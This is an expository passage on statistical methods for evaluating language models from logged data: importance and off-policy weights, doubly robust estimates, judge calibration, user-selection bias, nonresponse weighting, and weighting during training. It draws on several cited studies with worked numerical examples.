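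WildChat's conversations differ from current use in several ways. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the dataset, says that WildChat's users were mostly developers or people connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations they would avoid elsewhere.

Both studies gave every sampled conversation equal weight, and no published study appears to have reweighted WildChat to match a company's current traffic. In the closest work, Shi and colleagues reweighted one programming benchmark to predict scores on another. They treat extreme weights as a warning that the source needs more varied prompts.

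Reweighting WildChat by conversation length would lose little precision. If half of current conversations had no more than two user messages, each short conversation would get a weight of about 0.75 and each longer one about 1.5, and the effective sample size would still be 88% of the original. An auditor would need the company to publish the current mix of lengths, but not the conversations. Reweighting would improve the forecast only if failure rates vary with length and are similar in old and new conversations of the same length.

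It would do little for the agentic categories, because WildChat has almost no conversations in which a model uses tools. A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt (2026)* found huge spikes in the dataset's later daily traffic. It used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the activity that wasn't real conversation.

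## Weighting logged outputs to judge or train a new model

Replay works when someone can grade the new replies. But some outcomes, such as whether the user bought the product or merged the suggested code, exist only for the reply the user received. To estimate how a new model would do on these outcomes, a developer has to use the log. The log differs from the new deployment because its prompts came from the old model's users and the old model wrote its replies.

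Let $\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the old model answers prompt $x$ with reply $y$, and let $\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)$ be the same for the new model. The importance weight of a logged prompt and reply is

$$w(x,y)=\underbrace{\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}}_{\text{prompts}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}}_{\text{replies}}.$$

The first factor is the same kind of weight that makes test prompts match deployment. The second is the off-policy weight, named after off-policy evaluation, which uses an older system's records to estimate how a new system would perform.

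Suppose the mix of prompts stays the same, so the first factor is 1. The old model gives short replies 80% of the time and long ones 20% of the time, and users are satisfied with 50% of the short replies and 75% of the long ones. Average satisfaction in the log is 55%. If the new model gives short replies 40% of the time, each short reply gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each long one gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 × 50% + 0.2 × 3 × 75% = 65%.

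This calculation assumes that users react to a given reply the same way whichever model wrote it. It also requires overlap, meaning the old model must have some chance of writing every reply the new one would write.

Writing $r_i$ for the off-policy weight of logged reply $i$, the self-normalized estimate is the Hájek average, $\sum_i r_iY_i/\sum_i r_i$. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, give the doubly robust form for language models:

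$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\{Y_i-\hat g(x_i,y_i)\}.$$

Here $\hat g$ is a judge model's predicted score, $N$ is the number of fresh replies from the new model, and $n$ is the number of logged replies with known outcomes. If the judge predicted 60% satisfaction for every reply in the example, the second term would be 0.8 × 0.5 × (−10) + 0.2 × 3 × 15 = 5 points. Adding this to the judge's 60% gives 65% again.

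### Why long replies are a problem

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the off-policy weight is a product:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Small differences between the models multiply. Suppose the new model diverges from the old one by 0.02 per token, measured by KL divergence. On replies that the new model writes, its probability for each token is then typically about 2% higher than the old model's. Over 500 tokens the divergence adds up to 10, and since the required sample grows roughly as the exponential of the divergence, the developer needs about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, logged replies.

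| Tokens per reply | Total divergence | Logged replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 3 |
| 200 | 4 | 55 |
| 500 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 485 million |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and measuring rare outcomes takes more logged replies. A company with a million logged replies could evaluate this new model on 500-token replies but not on 1,000-token ones.

With too few replies, most weights are close to zero. The weighted term in the doubly robust estimate is then also close to zero, as Xiang and colleagues show in a simulation with 1,000 labeled records, so it leaves the judge's errors uncorrected. The self-normalized estimate instead depends mostly on the outcomes of the few replies with the largest weights.

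Most outcomes don't depend on the exact wording of a reply, so an analyst can weight on a summary of it, such as its length, which was enough in the example above. Xiang and colleagues convert each prompt and reply into a text embedding and choose the weights that bring the labeled old replies as close as possible to the new ones. In the method's basic form, each old reply's weight is the share of new replies that have it as their nearest neighbor. The method needs no token probabilities, and it outperformed the competing estimators in the paper's experiments. But every new reply has a nearest neighbor, even if nothing in the log resembles it, so the analyst also has to check the distances.

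### Systems with a few options

The weights are much easier to manage when a system chooses from a fixed list. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulate a recommender with 10,000 items and a new system that picks evenly among the 10 best. They compare a log of items chosen uniformly at random with a log of the 10 items that noisy predictions ranked highest. Estimates from 1,000 records of the top-ranked items were as accurate as those from 100,000 random records.

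In 1,000 random records, the system would have shown one of the 10 best items only once on average. That record would have a weight of 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000, so the estimated success rate would be 100% if the user clicked and 0% if not. The paper's simulated estimates cluster at these two values.

A log concentrated on promising items can miss items that the new system would choose. Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform logging is the safest choice when the designer knows nothing about either the new system or the outcomes. When both are known, the best logging probabilities are proportional to the new system's probability for an item times the square root of that item's success rate. A company can choose its logging probabilities before it collects the data, whereas a trial statistician usually has to take the registry as it is.

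### One missing sequence

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) show in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that weighting can go badly wrong even with short outputs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to write secure code. In one task, the model completes a function that compares two secret tokens. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time the test takes can leak information about the secret. These failures were so rare that 2,000 samples typically contained none.

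The researchers therefore sampled from an altered model. They applied the change that fine-tuning had made to the token probabilities in reverse, strongly enough to make failures common. In one batch, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. Weighting each failure by its probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the altered one gives an estimate of the original failure rate. These weights are calculated the same way as they would be for outputs from a deployment log.

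In a separate experiment, they varied the strength of the alteration and compared the weighted estimates of 35 failure rates with direct counts. At two steps beyond the recommended strength, every estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. At three steps, the median error was only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At two steps, a single sequence had supplied 99.1% of that estimate, and it did not appear among the 1,024 outputs at three steps. The altered model still failed often, but in other ways. The experiment used one random seed, so it can't establish how often such large errors occur.

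The researchers also tested longer outputs, whole functions from a security benchmark. For each of 12 failure rates, they checked how many of the failing programs in the direct sample also appeared in the altered model's batch.

| Failing programs also in the batch | Weighted estimate ÷ direct count | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
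| 61% | 4.56 | 1.26 |
| 82% | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 94% to 100% (six rates) | 0.80 to 1.37 | 1.16 to 1.88 |

Weighting worked well when the batch contained nearly all of the relevant failures. In the first row, the weighted estimate was about 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran only from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count, because resampling a batch can't produce failures that the batch lacks. In the second row, the batch happened to include one rare failure, and the estimate depended mostly on it.

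The last column comes from the researchers' preferred method. It uses the token probabilities of the sampled failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as the alteration weakens, and extends that trend to the fine-tuned model. In the main evaluation, 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three. The method avoids the worst errors of weighting, but it assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line, and nobody can check that without observing the rare failures directly.

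### Weighting against fresh replies

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared off-policy weights with simply generating new replies. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and five configurations:

- Llama 3.3 70B, whose replies served as the log
- the same model and system prompt with a different random seed
- the same model with a new system prompt
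- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a configuration that gave deliberately confusing, low-quality replies

A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every reply. The reference scores came from GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much. The researchers calibrated the judge on a sample of these reference scores, meaning they learned what reference score to expect for each judge score. They then measured how often each method ranked two configurations correctly.

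| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Logged replies, self-normalized weights | 38% |
| Logged replies, stabilized weights | 47% |
| Fresh replies, uncalibrated judge | 91% |
| Fresh replies, calibrated judge | 94% |
| Fresh replies plus weighted correction (doubly robust) | 94% |

A coin flip would get 50%. The weighted correction in the last row added nothing to the fresh replies.

The effective sample sizes explain much of the failure. The third column gives the effective share after the researchers smoothed the weights to make them less extreme. The last column gives the share of logged replies that the configuration might plausibly have written, using a cutoff that 90% of its own replies would meet.

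| Configuration | Effective share, raw weights | Effective share, stabilized | Logged replies typical of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| New system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

Changing only the system prompt reduced 4,961 replies to the equivalent of about 30. The first row compares two identical configurations, so every weight should be 1 and the effective share should be 100%, but it was lower. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the programming interface split text into tokens inconsistently or returned slightly different probabilities each time. In this experiment the model's probabilities were known only approximately, and small errors multiply over a long reply. This weakens a reason for trusting off-policy weights more than weights for patients, which is that a model's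 probabilities are known.

Stabilizing the weights raised the effective share but did not fix the rankings. The researchers attribute this to poor coverage, because the log contained too few replies of the kind the other configurations would write. The weights support this explanation. An effective share of 95% means that the weights are nearly equal, so the weighted average is close to the plain average of the logged replies, which is the same whichever configuration the analyst is evaluating. This would also explain why the stabilized estimates had small errors (about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, similar to those from fresh replies) but ranked the configurations no better than chance. The error figures exclude the unhelpful configuration, and the others were of similar quality, so nearly the same estimate could be close to the true value for each of them.

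Landesberg and Narayan recommend generating fresh replies whenever the developer can run the new model, and reserve weighting for short outputs, choices among tools, and models that are almost the same. They suggest relying on logged replies only if at least 70% are typical of the new model, a threshold that only the identical configuration met in their experiment.

### Checking the judge under a new model

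Fresh replies still need scores, and a judge calibrated on the old model's replies can score the new model's replies wrongly. If the judge favors long replies, and the new model writes more of them without being more helpful, the new model's scores will be too high. This is a conditional shift, meaning that replies with the same judge score differ in true quality depending on which model wrote them.

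The check that Landesberg and Narayan propose is simple. Let $f(S,X)$ be the true score expected from judge score $S$ and other features $X$, such as the reply's length. The evaluator collects about 50 to 200 trusted labels $Y$ on the new model's replies and tests whether

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y-f(S,X)]=0.$$

If the average difference is clearly not zero, the evaluator either recalibrates the judge for the new model or declines to report a score. With 100 labels and a typical difference of 0.2 between the true and predicted scores, the standard error is 0.02. The check would then usually detect an average error of 0.06 but often miss one of 0.03.

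Three of the four configurations passed. The deliberately unhelpful one failed because the calibrated judge overrated its replies by an average of 0.31, nearly a third of the scale. In another experiment, on code, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065. The check covers only the average, so opposite errors on different subjects can cancel out.

The trusted labels in this experiment came from GPT-5, though in practice they would usually come from people. The experiment therefore measures how well one model's scores predict another's. If both models share a preference that people don't have, such as for confident phrasing, neither the calibration nor the check would reveal it.

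### When users choose the model

Many services let users pick a model, so comparing two models can be misleading even when both appear in the log. Suppose professional editors approve 40% of summaries and other users approve 80%, whichever of two equally good models, A or B, wrote them. If editors make up three-quarters of A's users and a quarter of B's, the log will show 50% approval for A and 70% for B. Weighting can correct this if the log records who is an editor. If it doesn't, off-policy weights won't help, because the difference comes from who rated the summaries.

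Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine three sources of data to deal with this: a large log, a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, and replay of each model on stored prompts. Let $x$ be the prompt and any other recorded context, and $y$ the reply. The experiment provides a scoring rule, $r^*(x,y)$, the average rating that randomly assigned users give to reply $y$ in context $x$. Replay provides the replies. The value of model $a$ is then

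$$\mu(a)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{replay of }a}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]\Big].$$

The scoring rule has to come from the experiment because, in the log, a reply's style is correlated with which model wrote it and therefore with who was reading. A terse summary might have low ratings only because editors chose the terse model. Random assignment removes that correlation between style and reader. The log does not help make the comparison valid and is useful only for reducing noise in the estimates, for example by supplying a first guess at the scoring rule that the experiment then corrects.

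The experiment's plain average rating for each model is also unbiased, but it uses only that model's ratings. A scoring rule pools users' ratings of every model's replies and can predict which model would do best in a particular context. It still needs overlap, meaning that the experiment must include replies like those in the replay. The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment, so an unreleased model with a new style of reply would need ratings of its own.

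Jin and Syrgkanis also assume that the contexts in the experiment have the same distribution as those in the target population. If the experiment ran only on free accounts and the company wants to know about paying customers, the formula gives the value for free accounts. Applying the result to other customers would require weighting the contexts, which they leave to the literature on generalizing trials. The method also applies only to single replies. In a longer conversation, the user's hidden preferences affect later messages and therefore later replies.

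The paper tests six ways of combining the log with the experiment. In one benchmark, 20 models had each summarized the same 48 news articles, and a language model had graded the summaries. The researchers simulated the users' choices and the experiment by resampling these grades. The table shows regret, which is how much worse the recommended model's summary scored than the best available summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

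| Simulated data | Experiment only | Log only | Both, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 logged, 20 randomized | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 logged, 200 randomized | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 logged, 20 randomized | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 logged, 200 randomized | 0.0118 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |

The log seems to help when there are only 20 randomized ratings and no longer helps by 200, but the apparent gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so its results in the first and third rows should differ only by chance, and they differ by 0.003, which is about the size of those gains. The log alone also did almost as well as the pooled method, which suggests that the simulated users' choices caused little bias to correct. Under a stricter score that only excellent summaries could do well on, the experiment-only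 method had the lowest average regret, 0.038, compared with 0.042 for pooling and 0.048 for the log alone.

### Feedback from only some users

Even when a system assigns models at random, most users never rate a reply. If 10% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, a model that satisfies 80% of its users will have satisfied only 57% of those who leave one.

The usual correction adds another weight, equal to 1 divided by the estimated probability that a user in that situation leaves a rating. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, combine this weight with off-policy weights. Their health coach is a language model that decides at each turn whether to use one of three tools and whether to answer briefly or in detail. They weight only those decisions and leave the text model unchanged, so each turn has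 eight options instead of countless possible replies. They capped the off-policy weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

Users rated 280 of 350 turns. Always using a tool had a higher estimated score than never using one (0.30 against 0.04) on a combined measure of satisfaction and successful tool use. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool did worse on both satisfaction and the objective measure. The pilot had only seven users, split among four such groups, so these differences could reflect individual people.

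The correction also depends on what the log records. It works if, among users with the same recorded features, those who leave ratings are as satisfied as those who don't. In the 57% example, the decision to leave a rating depends on satisfaction. Unless the recorded features account for that, some bias remains after weighting. Measuring it requires ratings from users who would normally stay silent.

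### Weighting the training data

The same weights can also change how a developer trains a model. Training normally minimizes the average loss over the source data. To train for a different population, the developer minimizes a weighted average instead:

$$\min_h\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $h$ is the model and $\ell$ its loss on one example. Under covariate shift and overlap, the expected value of the weighted loss equals the loss in the target population, for the same reason that a weighted failure rate does.

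That equality doesn't mean the weights will improve the model. In a 2000 paper on covariate shift, Shimodaira argued that the weights matter when the model is misspecified, meaning that no version of it fits the truth everywhere. Suppose the true outcome is $x^2$ and the developer fits a straight line. In the source, 45% of records have $x=0$, 45% have $x=1$ and 10% have $x=2$. In the target, the shares are 10%, 45% and 45%.

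| | Prediction at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | Mean squared error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 4 | |
| Line fitted without weights | −0.21 | 1.42 | 3.05 | 0.49 |
| Line fitted with weights | −0.95 | 1.42 | 3.79 | 0.19 |

The line can't fit all three points, and the weights make it fit best where the target has most of its records. If the developer added a squared term, the model could fit every point and the weights would make no difference. If the data were noisy and the model correct, the weights would only add variance.

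As a compromise, Shimodaira also proposed raising each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the data are unweighted, at 1 the weights apply in full, and values in between give more stable estimates than full weighting but introduce some bias. According to Kimura and Hino, later work found that weighting can be necessary even for flexible, nonparametric models if they are misspecified. They also describe weighted cross-validation, which applies the weights to the held-out errors used to choose between models. Unweighted errors can rank models wrongly, as they did in the simulation by Steingrimsson and colleagues.

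### Large networks that fit every example

Modern neural networks can often fit their training data perfectly, which puts them closer to the case where weights don't matter. Byrd and Lipton tested this on several kinds of network and dataset in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). The weights had a strong effect early in training, but it faded. For most of the weight ratios they tried, from 256:1 to 1:256, networks trained long enough were indistinguishable from networks trained without weights.

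Once a network classifies every training example correctly and with near certainty, each example's loss is so close to zero that multiplying it by 256 makes little difference. Weighting the examples therefore changes the order in which the network learns them more than it changes the final network. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters and so keeps the network from fitting every example with total confidence, restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Developers who want the example weights to matter therefore also have to choose the strength of the L2 penalty, and Byrd and Lipton point out that nobody knows how to choose it for a given set of weights.

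*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) offers a theoretical explanation of why the effect of the weights fades. It attributes the fading to the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. When a boundary can separate the training classes completely, gradient descent tends toward one with a wide margin between them, and that margin depends more on where the examples lie than on their weights. The paper also analyzes how well the resulting models generalize and cases in which the training procedure learns the weights itself.

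The weights' influence should fade less when a language model learns from a large body of text, because the next word is often unpredictable even for a perfect model and so the loss can't fall to zero. A small fine-tuning dataset that the model sees many times is closer to Byrd and Lipton's setting.

### Models trained on other users' prompts

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* shows how much a model might gain from better-matched training data. The study, called LENS, fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on WildChat data from one population, then tested them on prompts from another, such as a later month, a different group of users or another region. It compared each model's replies with those of the same base model fine-tuned on data from the test population, and GPT-4o picked the better reply in each pair. The table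 averages over the three base models.

| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity of prompts | Comparisons lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The similarity score, called MAUVE, compares the prompts' embeddings. Random samples from the whole dataset score 0.96 against one another. Across all 192 combinations of training and test data, the mismatched model lost 73% of comparisons, though this figure doesn't measure how much worse the losing replies were.

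Prompt similarity predicts the losses poorly. Prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between time periods, yet models mismatched by user group lost about twice as often as models mismatched by time. One reason may be that the tests over time were easier on the mismatched model, because its opponent had trained on all the months up to the test, including the ones the mismatched model had seen. Some heavy users also sent the same template repeatedly, so a model trained on their group may have seen near copies of the test prompts.

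LENS did not try weighting, so nobody knows how much of the loss weighting would recover. It is most likely to help across time periods, because their prompts overlap substantially. For regions with a similarity of 0.05, a few prompts would get most of the weight, and adding even a modest number of prompts from the new region would probably help more.

### Clipped weights in reinforcement learning

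Reinforcement learning for language models also routinely uses off-policy weights. The model writes a batch of replies, a grader scores them, and the developer updates the model several times on the same batch. After the first update, the replies come from an older version of the model. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each token by its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, also clips this ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving the model further from the old version on the same batch doesn't improve the training objective.

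Weighting tokens one at a time avoids multiplying hundreds of ratios together, which can make evaluations of long replies unreliable. If every token in a 500-token reply has a ratio of 1.02, the weight for the whole reply is about 20,000, but no single token comes near the limit of 1.2. Weighting this way introduces bias, because a token's ratio ignores how the earlier tokens changed the chance of reaching that point in the reply. The bias is tolerable in training because each update is small and the developer soon replaces the batch with fresh replies. An estimate of a new model's failure rate isn't corrected by fresh replies unless someone runs the model and grades them.
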